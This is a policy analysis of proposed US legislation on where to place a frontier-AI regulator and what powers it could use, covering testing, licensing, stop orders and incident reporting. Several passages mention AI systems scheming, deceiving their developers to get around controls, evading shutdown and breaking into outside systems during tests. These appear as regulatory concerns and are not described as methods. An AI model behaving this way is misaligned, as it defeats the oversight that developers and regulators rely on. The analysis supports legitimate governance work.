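The Commerce Department is the most popular choice in Congress. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all put their regulator there, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would formally establish CAISI within the department, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

This option is attractive because two of the necessary offices already exist. CAISI can assess what a model can do. BIS, the export control bureau, has investigators and can impose penalties, and its chip controls give it some information about who buys advanced hardware. Neither can order a safety test, but a statute could grant that power and let each office use the other's information.

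The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of December 2024 shows how this might work. It would have placed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new under secretary of commerce with national security experience, whom the president would appoint with Senate confirmation. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), a statement of support from the Center for AI Policy, calls the post an assistant secretary, but the bill makes it an under secretary, which is a higher rank. The rank matters inside the department because under secretaries also lead BIS and NIST. The new official would have had the same rank as those leaders, without power to overrule them, so the secretary of commerce would have had to settle disputes.

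The bill, as introduced in the Senate, gave the department 180 days to open the office. The under secretary would have had one year from enactment to design the evaluation that developers would use, issue standards for adversarial testing and write the regulations. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. Eight other agencies, including the Energy Department, the NSA and CISA, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have kept the best feature of the committee, its mix of expertise, while putting one person in charge.

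The office's 90-day review before deployment also drew on CFIUS. The office had to explain any prohibition. The developer could then ask for another review, which could take 90 days, or appeal to the secretary of commerce, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Going through all three steps in turn could take about nine months, more than twice the maximum for a foreign investment. The Center for AI Policy still called the bill business-friendly because it included a presumption of approval. The center also reported penalties of up to $1 million a day for known violations, and possible jail time.

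The objection to Commerce is that its main job, set by statute, is to foster, promote and develop American commerce, while an AI safety office would restrain some of the country's most successful exporters. There is already evidence of this conflict. In September 2026 the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was one of the two co-hosts, according to Forkast. Under the 2024 bill, the Commerce Secretary would decide every developer's appeal.

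BIS is the best evidence that the department can function despite this conflict. For decades it has blocked sales that American companies wanted to make, even though its department also promotes exports. But BIS has its own statute and penalties, and its cases usually concern a foreign buyer. An AI safety office would more often stop American companies from selling to Americans. If Congress puts the office in Commerce, it should at least have someone other than the secretary hear appeals, and require the office to tell Congress when a political appointee overrules its technical staff.

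The 2024 bill also left the State Department off its list of eight cooperating agencies, although the president could have added it. This weakness would be easy to fix.

### The Energy Department

The argument for the Department of Energy is strongest for the most secret tests. A tester checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to recognize a correct answer, and most people who can do so work or have worked in the department's weapons laboratories. The senators' 2024 outline, in AGORA's copy, refers to the department's experience with "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The laboratories could also run a developer's model on their own supercomputers without putting it on an outside network.

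In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), which would use these facilities. The secretary of energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, a developer would hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make the model work. The fine for refusing, or for deploying a model without complying, would be at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, which would hurt most companies but is only about 7% of the $5 billion in revenue at which the July FRONTIER text begins to apply its heaviest duties.

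The program would cover much more than the 2024 bill. The program's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators or tries to subvert their oversight. The testers would use jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect in the real world, arrange classified third-party assessments where feasible, and give each developer a formal report.

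However, the bill would ban deployment only by developers that do not take part or that withhold material. A developer that cooperates fully could release its model even after alarming test results. The sponsors wanted to gather evidence first and decide on permanent rules later. Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, licensing and whether to create a new agency, and would update it every year. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which the bill defines roughly as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, act autonomously for long periods and modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Those options could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

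That order made more sense in 2025 than it does now. A year of gathering evidence is useful when nobody knows whether the danger is real, but models have since broken into outside systems during tests, and the administration has restricted two companies' releases. Congress could keep the 90-day start and add a power to delay a release while the department investigates.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill but found two gaps. The first was that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill's definition of a developer does include someone who has only taken steps to start a training run, but no developer would have to notify the department at that point. The second was that the permanent plan did not have to address other countries. MIRI wanted the plan to explain how the government could be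 confident that nobody was building superintelligence abroad, most likely through agreements it could verify. It also thought that a working domestic program would make the United States more credible in negotiations.

The Department of Energy has a conflict of interest too. It supports AI research and uses AI in its own laboratories, so it would be regulating companies whose products it wants. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because those roles conflicted. Energy also has much less experience than Commerce in policing private technology companies. Even so, the idea has support beyond its original sponsors, and a broader proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an evaluation program with the same name in the same department.

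### A new agency

A new agency would have only one mission, and Congress could write its powers for AI instead of adapting rules for exports or weapons research. The most ambitious proposal is the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. In a statement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar argued that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

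The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), it would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who tried to get around the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A company building or selling advanced AI would also need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Advanced AI here means systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in the Commerce and Energy bills.

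The bill would immediately pause work on such systems until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause would therefore last as long as it took to set up the department.

Earlier agencies give a rough idea of how long that might be. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 1974, and it opened in January 1975 with the regulatory staff of the old Atomic Energy Commission. President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies joined it the following March. Both opened within about four months because they inherited working organizations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to build more from scratch and took a year, from July 2010 to July 2011. It then had no director for almost six months and, during that time, could not use some of its powers over companies other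 than banks.

A Department of Artificial Intelligence could take over CAISI, but it would still need to hire licensing staff, inspectors and lawyers, and it would compete with AI companies for experts. It would also have to write its rules before the pause could end. Finishing this work within a year looks optimistic. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, though one who wanted AI development to resume would have a strong reason to fill them quickly.

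Much of the opposition is to the ban, not the agency. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he objects to a permanent ban imposed by one country. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit. This is a fair criticism of the bill's definition, since those traits include an ability to deceive people, but Congress could create the department without adopting that definition.

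ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes moving the government's testing institute out of Commerce and turning it into an independent regulator under a commission. That would shorten the start-up period, since the testers would already be at work. ControlAI accepts that leaving Commerce has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that Congress could reasonably choose Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a CFIUS-like body instead. This suggests that ControlAI, though a strong supporter of regulation, considers the regulator's powers more important than its location.

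A cabinet department would have a clear advantage in foreign affairs because its secretary would deal directly with foreign ministers and have no other portfolio. The Sanders–Casar bill is also the only one of the three bills on where to place the body that includes an explicit international duty. It would require the department to work with the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence.

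### Why not the military or the intelligence agencies

ControlAI rules out placing the regulator in the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) or the intelligence community. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) says that legal considerations, including the rules on "US persons", would make it hard for a regulator there to deal with American AI companies. These rules limit how military and intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans, including American companies, and a regulator would need to collect such information routinely.

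This obstacle could be overcome if companies consent to share information, as they do when they work with the NSA today, or if Congress writes an exception. The administration has already given the NSA and the director of national intelligence leading roles in its own arrangements.

A better reason to keep the regulator civilian is that developers and foreign governments would probably trust it more. A developer might hesitate to give its model weights to an agency whose work includes breaking into computer networks, because the agency could use a model that is good at hacking in its own operations. Foreign governments would have even more reason to be suspicious. If an agreement called for American officials to visit a Chinese data center, China would be much less likely to admit them if they worked for an intelligence agency. The regulator could still get help from intelligence agencies.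 Under the 2024 Commerce bill, NSA employees would have worked on loan in a civilian office, which seems better than lending civilian staff to the NSA.

### The case that existing agencies are enough

Opponents of any new body argue that the government should regulate harmful acts rather than the technology. Someone who wants to build a biological or nuclear weapon needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, and federal agencies already control dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. Hacking is a crime whatever software the hacker uses. When AI enters a regulated industry, the existing regulator usually understands that industry far better than an AI office would. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, lists many examples, although it favors a new agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in medical devices, and laws against discrimination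 in hiring apply when software makes the decision.

The Carolina Principles take this position, and all 20 members of the G20 endorsed them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and the other co-host, said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem", Forkast reported. A specialized regulator could also come to depend on the few companies it oversees for information and future staff. In June 2026 the government used an existing law to get two models withdrawn within days.

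This argument is convincing for AI in medicine or banking, where someone is already responsible for the result, but much weaker for the frontier model itself. Verma and colleagues point out that NIST's guidance is mostly advisory, the Federal Trade Commission's authority is limited to consumer protection and competition, and the FDA's covers only health care. None of them can require a developer to test a general-purpose model for its ability to help make weapons, or ask what the model is doing inside the company before its release. No industry's regulator is responsible for loss of control. The June episode supports the other side at least as much, since officials had no safety law to use.

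Congress could fill the gap by giving new powers to an existing office, which is more or less what the Commerce bills propose. That would answer much of the objection to a new body, because it would avoid a new bureaucracy and a long start-up period. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about a Department of Artificial Intelligence, but not a good reason to leave the law as it is.

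### How the four placements compare

No single placement is best on every count, but Congress could combine them. A practical arrangement would put the daily work in Commerce, have Energy's laboratories run the classified tests, and send disputed releases to a small committee that includes the State Department. This could start sooner than a new agency, and the secretary of commerce would not have the final say on disputed releases. It would reduce the conflict between oversight and Commerce's duty to promote business, but not remove it. If Congress considers that conflict the greatest danger, it should accept a slower start and build a new agency around CAISI's staff.

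| | Interagency committee | Commerce | Energy | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Members already exist; CFIUS has a nominal limit of 120 days per case | Office in 180 days and rules within a year under the 2024 bill | Program in 90 days under the 2025 bill | Four months to a year for earlier agencies to open, with rules to follow |
| **Expertise** | Broad, but on loan; no laboratory of its own | AI testing at CAISI, enforcement and chip controls at BIS | Strongest on nuclear weapons and large-scale computing | Has to recruit, unless it inherits CAISI |
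| **Secrecy** | Good access to intelligence; CFIUS tells the public very little | Would need help from other agencies with the most sensitive tests | Cleared staff and classified facilities already in place | Has to build secure facilities or borrow them |
| **Conflict of mission** | Members have competing aims, and no one department is responsible | High: the department's duty is to promote business | Moderate: the department supports and uses AI | Lowest at first, though it could grow close to the companies it regulates |
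| **Ability to speak for the country abroad** | Good: the State Department has a seat | Some experience through export controls; the 2024 bill did not name the State Department | Experience with nuclear agreements; the 2025 bill has no international duty | Potentially the strongest: a cabinet secretary with a duty to seek agreements |

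## What powers the body would have over developers

A well-placed oversight body could still be weak if developers can ignore it. Congress could let the body collect reports, test models, set standards, license releases, stop a model in an emergency, or limit how fast a company's models improve, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The three bills that would put a regulator in Commerce combine these powers differently.

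One of them, the FRONTIER Act, exists in two versions. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would override some of those laws. The FRONTIER Act deadlines and fines below come from the July version.

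Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. It is the only one of the three with current support from both parties.

### Which developers would owe these duties

The July FRONTIER text covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of these models would have to report incidents and publish some information about each release. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety plan and hire an annual auditor. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to let in a government-licensed tester.

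A fixed compute threshold goes stale because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months, the same rate that MIRI gave in its reply to the senators. The July text requires a review of the threshold every two years, which is long enough for three halvings:

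10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

By the first review, a company could use an eighth of the computation to train a model as capable as one at the original threshold, and it would have no obligations under the bill. The time it takes for the computation needed to halve may have changed since 2024. If AI's help with research has cut it to four months, the computation needed would halve six times in two years, and an equally capable model would need only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

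The official in charge could not correct for this, because the U.S. House of Representatives text allows only increases in the threshold, even though the official must consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency." The bill's emergency power has the same gap. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the secretary of commerce could not use that power and would have to fall back on export controls or persuasion.

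A better design would use a computation threshold only to decide which models to test, and would let the regulator raise or lower that threshold. The heavier duties would then depend on the test results.

### Reporting and incident notice

Under the July text, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The June discussion draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

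Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals a model's weights or gains unauthorized access to them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This exception makes some sense, because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. But it also means the government might not hear promptly about some of the best early evidence of misbehavior.

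Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is one of the bill's most useful provisions, because the June executive order gives the government no right to know what a company is doing with a model before release. But the developer writes the summary, so its quality depends on the developer's own monitoring.

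The penalty for breaking the reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day, which is small for a company with $1 billion to spend on AI.

The power to require reports from developers is the least controversial. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on having developers implement and publish safety plans, even though the federal government has resisted state regulation. The SAFE AI Act would require safety plans and incident reports. A reporting law alone doesn't let the official who receives an alarming report act on it, so every serious proposal adds at least one stronger power.

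### Access for testing, and who does it

The main disagreement about testing is whether government employees or private firms should do it. Both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators that the government approves.

Under the July text, a firm would apply to the Commerce Department for a license, describing its methods, staff and funding, and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A very large developer would hire a licensed firm as its verifier and would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the department at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. The department could order an extra assessment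 at any time.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could produce better tests, and private firms can usually pay specialists more than the government does.

Verifiers would be less accountable than Freedman suggests. The July text would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct. A verifier could lose its license for passing an unsafe model, but only after the harm. Verifiers also depend on developers for their income. A verifier with five customers that pay it equally would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left after a critical report. The department could reduce this pressure by choosing the verifier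 itself and billing the developer.

OpenAI's own legislative blueprint, published in June 2026, also assumes a new industry of private assessors. In a critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing "could be faster and more independent". The institute also objected that the blueprint's check before release depends on CAISI, and would be effective only if CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This second objection applies to any system of government tests.

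The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. This would answer MIRI's complaint that the government's tests come too late. In September, before introducing the MONITOR Act, Schiff similarly called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

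Developers worry about what outsiders would learn. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits in the June discussion draft could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text addressed much of this concern by letting a developer impose reasonable security rules on a verifier and redact the public version of the verifier's report. The reports would also be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The remaining risk is that an evaluator later takes a job with a competitor, and a waiting period could reduce it.

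### Binding standards and liability

The regulator can learn from a test what a model can do, but someone also has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Under the July text, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because a model expected to bring great advances in medicine could pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful model with the same ability to help make a weapon. Private verifiers would apply the standard, so two of them could reach different conclusions about similar models.

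The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that models must meet, with civil penalties for violations. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the bill as a floor that states could build on.

Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned outline that appears to be Cantwell's, proposes a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would write it together and publish it within six months. Examiners inside the companies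 would then check the safeguards, much as federal examiners do at large banks.

Hazard levels would suit AI better than a single pass mark, because a model can be dangerous in one way and harmless in others. Six months is optimistic, though, because a model's abilities can change when someone connects it to new tools, whereas a biosafety laboratory works with a known organism.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft Senate negotiators were considering in September included a more general rule, a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty adapts easily to new technology, but a developer may not learn what counted as reasonable until after something has gone wrong.

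Liability also applies after the fact, and it lets victims as well as officials enforce the law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check its own network, and the agent breaks into a hospital's system instead. The hospital could apparently recover damages from the developer without proving that anyone was careless, which ordinary negligence law would usually require. The rule seems less useful when a criminal deliberately uses a model for an attack, because the user intended the attack.

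Liability would give developers a good reason to prevent the kind of break-in that several models have already carried out. It would do less to prevent the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. OpenAI's blueprint also supports liability for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint states this as a single principle, without a workable legal standard. Another House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

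### Licensing

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A private verifier would evaluate the model, but the government would decide. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress likewise calls the administration's framework voluntary "in name only". If they are right, a form of licensing already exists, and Congress is mainly deciding whether it should have published rules.

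The best argument for licensing is that a developer cannot release a model until it has made its case, even if officials do nothing. Under an emergency power, the developer can release the model unless an official acts in time, possibly on incomplete evidence and against a large company's lawyers. That difference matters most for open models, which nobody can recall after release.

Critics object that licensing entrenches large firms. A company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department and a start-up often cannot, so incumbents may welcome a rule that burdens both. This suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI advocated licensing earlier in the debate, according to CSIS. But the objection is much weaker if only frontier models need a license. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, or trains a small one, would not need a license. Firms that needed one would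 already be spending enormous sums on training. A fixed threshold could catch smaller firms as hardware becomes cheaper, which is another reason to let the regulator adjust it.

The objection about delay is stronger. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them, so a month's wait would delay those repairs as well as the developer's revenue. Developers also update their models often. If five developers each made one major update a month, the regulator would receive 60 applications a year, and a backlog would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Congress could require a decision within, say, 30 days and let developers release minor updates after only notifying the regulator. It would then have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would protect developers from a slow regulator, but a dangerous model could be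 approved because the regulator lacked the staff to review it in time.

The Cato Institute objects to unpublished testing on rule-of-law grounds. A licensing statute with public criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would address that objection, though probably not Cato's broader dislike of government control over new products. Making a license depend on a classified benchmark would do very little to address the rule-of-law objection.

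On balance, licensing is easiest to justify for the few models that cross a capability threshold in testing, if the regulator faces a firm deadline. Requiring a license for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would cause more delay for less benefit.

### Emergency stop orders

A stop order is more drastic than licensing in that it can apply to a model people already use. But it is narrower, because the government has to find a specific danger first.

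The July FRONTIER text lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. The secretary must consult the under secretary in charge of AI security but does not need that official's agreement. The first step is a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The second is a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings for each renewal.

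The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the secretary decides in writing that the danger is too imminent. The developer can then ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence. An officer chosen by the secretary may conduct the hearing, so the first independent check is the federal court in Washington, D.C. Except for constitutional claims, that court can hear a challenge only after a final order.

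Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years. A year of maximum fines would total $3.65 billion, or 73% of the $5 billion revenue threshold for very large developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's fine of $1 million a day as enough to deter the largest companies.

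The July text would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not cite such a risk to repeat the June 2026 export control action. This would protect companies from improvised restrictions, but it would also make the definition of "imminent" very important.

An order to shut down a model is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill's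 lower harm threshold would let the government act in many cases that the July FRONTIER text does not cover. But if Congress passed both bills as written, a company might receive conflicting instructions from two departments.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would leave the decision to a judge. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the senators' 2024 framework included. The draft would use evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and developers could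 pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic had promised changes. Bot Mutiny reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had defended the contents as "sensible policies".

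One argument for giving the decision to a judge is that a court is less likely than a cabinet secretary to punish a company for political reasons. That could matter to Anthropic, which has been in a legal fight with the administration. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credited the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but asked whether a regulated company should write it.

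Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER text have similar harm thresholds, so the more important difference is whether the government can act before going to court. The July text lets the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge while the model may still be available. Stopping the model first, with court review soon afterward, makes more sense for a danger that is imminent by definition.

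### Limits on the pace of development

The powers described so far apply to one model at a time, but the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI regulate how quickly a developer moves from one model to the next. CAISI could require companies to set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep to them. It could also require them to maintain set levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without human direction.

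The argument for such a power is that a regulator needs time to understand one model before a company uses it to build the next. Licensing releases does not provide that time, because a company could use each internal model to help build a better one before any of them needed a license.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. An inspector can count chips and computing hours, while a developer and a regulator could argue for months about whether a new model is 20% or 50% more capable than the last. But an input limit becomes outdated, as a compute threshold does, because better algorithms produce more capability from the same computing power. The requirement for human oversight avoids that problem, but CAISI would have to define "meaningful" carefully, because one employee approving thousands of experiments a day would not provide much oversight.

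It is also unclear who would set the bounds. The draft refers to companies specifying them, so the power would be weak if CAISI had to accept whatever a company proposed and strong if it could demand a lower limit. Opponents can also argue that limiting only American developers would help their foreign competitors. This is a serious objection to imposing a strict limit, but a weaker one to having the power to impose it, because the United States could not promise another country to slow down if no agency had the authority to make American companies do so.

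The draft's biggest practical weakness is its 18-month delay for most measures, though the secretary of commerce would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, training a model to the same capability would by then need only about a fifth of the computation it needed at signing.

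The July FRONTIER text would not necessarily be faster. It gave the department 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and very large developers then had to hire a verifier within a year of the first license. Even if the department issued a license on the day it finished the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months before its first outside verifier started work. SAFE's sponsors could shorten that bill's delay by letting CAISI's existing staff begin testing while the permanent standards are being written.

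### How each proposal would handle a dangerous model

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. On day 0, a tester finds that the model can break into power plant control systems without human help. The table assumes that each oversight system is fully running unless noted otherwise, that the tester finishes its assessment the same day, and that the secretary of commerce acts on day 4 where the July FRONTIER text allows it.

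| Proposal | What happens | Can the developer release the model on day 30? |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER, July text, if the verifier finds an imminent risk** | The verifier alerts the secretary by day 3. The secretary issues a provisional order on day 4 and tells Congress by day 7. The developer has until day 14 to request a hearing and gets a decision by day 44. The order lapses on day 49 unless a final order replaces it. | No |
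| **FRONTIER, July text, if the verifier finds inadequate safeguards but no imminent risk** | The verifier reports to the department and the developer by day 7. The developer proposes fixes by day 14, the verifier judges them by day 21, and the department receives both documents by day 28. | Yes, unless the secretary finds an imminent risk |
| **MONITOR** | The finding becomes part of the government's decision on whether to approve the model. | Only with approval |
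| **SAFE, after 18 months** | A government evaluator makes the finding, ideally before the developer's own staff start using the model. The secretary can block the release. | Not if the secretary blocks it |
| **SAFE, in the first 18 months** | The secretary can issue an emergency halting order, if someone reports the finding. | Yes, unless the secretary issues an order |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Once the homeland security secretary learns of the danger, the secretary can consult the other two officials and order a shutdown. | Yes, unless the secretary issues an order |
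| **Anthropic's draft** | The evaluator reports an imminent risk to the Commerce Department by day 3. The department then asks a judge to block the model. | Yes, unless the judge rules in time |

The tester's discovery would not by itself count as a critical safety incident under the July text, because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. The developer's 72-hour reporting duty would therefore not apply. Whether the government is warned would depend on whether the verifier judges the risk to be imminent while the model is still on the company's servers and a month from release.

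A cautious verifier would probably say yes, but one that hoped to keep its client could reasonably call the problem serious and fixable. The model could then go on sale two days after the department received the paperwork. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence to the FRONTIER Act that bars release while a verifier's finding of inadequate safeguards remains unresolved. That would create a limited form of licensing that applied only to models that had already failed a test.

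## How the body would share work with other regulators and the states

The powers in these bills would apply to models that other agencies already oversee in particular uses. If a software company builds an X-ray reader on a frontier model, the FDA reviews the reader as a medical device. If a bank uses the same model to decide on loans, bank examiners will want to know how the bank checks those decisions. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict foreigners' access to the model, while CISA, which helps protect infrastructure from hackers, has to consider what the model could do to a power grid.

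Suppose the oversight body then finds that the model deceives its operators and orders the developer to retrain it within a week. The maker of the X-ray reader generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Until the FDA finishes that review, a hospital can keep using the old model that the oversight body considers dangerous, switch to the retrained model that the FDA has not reviewed, or stop using the reader.

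The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 caused a cruder version of this problem, since any American hospital or bank that relied on the model lost access to it. The legal commentary *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) concludes that events apparently took the government by surprise.

### Why agencies overlap

Overlap of this kind is normal in American government. According to Jotwell, a journal where law professors review new scholarship, fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi 2012) is the standard work on the subject, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) based a recommendation on it. The term "shared regulatory space" covers two kinds of overlap: duplicated duties, and separate statutes that give several agencies related parts of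 one job. Most AI cases are of the second kind, since the FDA and CISA would rarely ask the same question about a model.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* argues that merging the agencies would not solve the problem. A Department of Artificial Intelligence that took over AI medical devices would need its own doctors and would still have to work with the FDA on every device that combined AI with ordinary hardware. Biber (2012), replying to the article, describes whether to combine decisions or split them up as a permanent question. A single official who makes all the decisions can weigh better diagnoses against a weapons risk, but may neglect whichever goal attracts less attention.

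Whether two agencies' powers overlap is a separate question from whether they coordinate. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, use Congress's restructuring of bank regulation to show the harm of confusing the two. Some overlap may be worth keeping for frontier models. If CAISI and the NSA had to share their results, both could test a model for hacking ability, and one might catch what the other missed.

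### Ways to divide a decision

Freeman and Rossi's article discusses requirements that agencies interact, formal agreements between them, and joint policymaking. The table breaks these into more specific instruments and adds staff lending.

| Instrument | How it works | Who can hold up a decision | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
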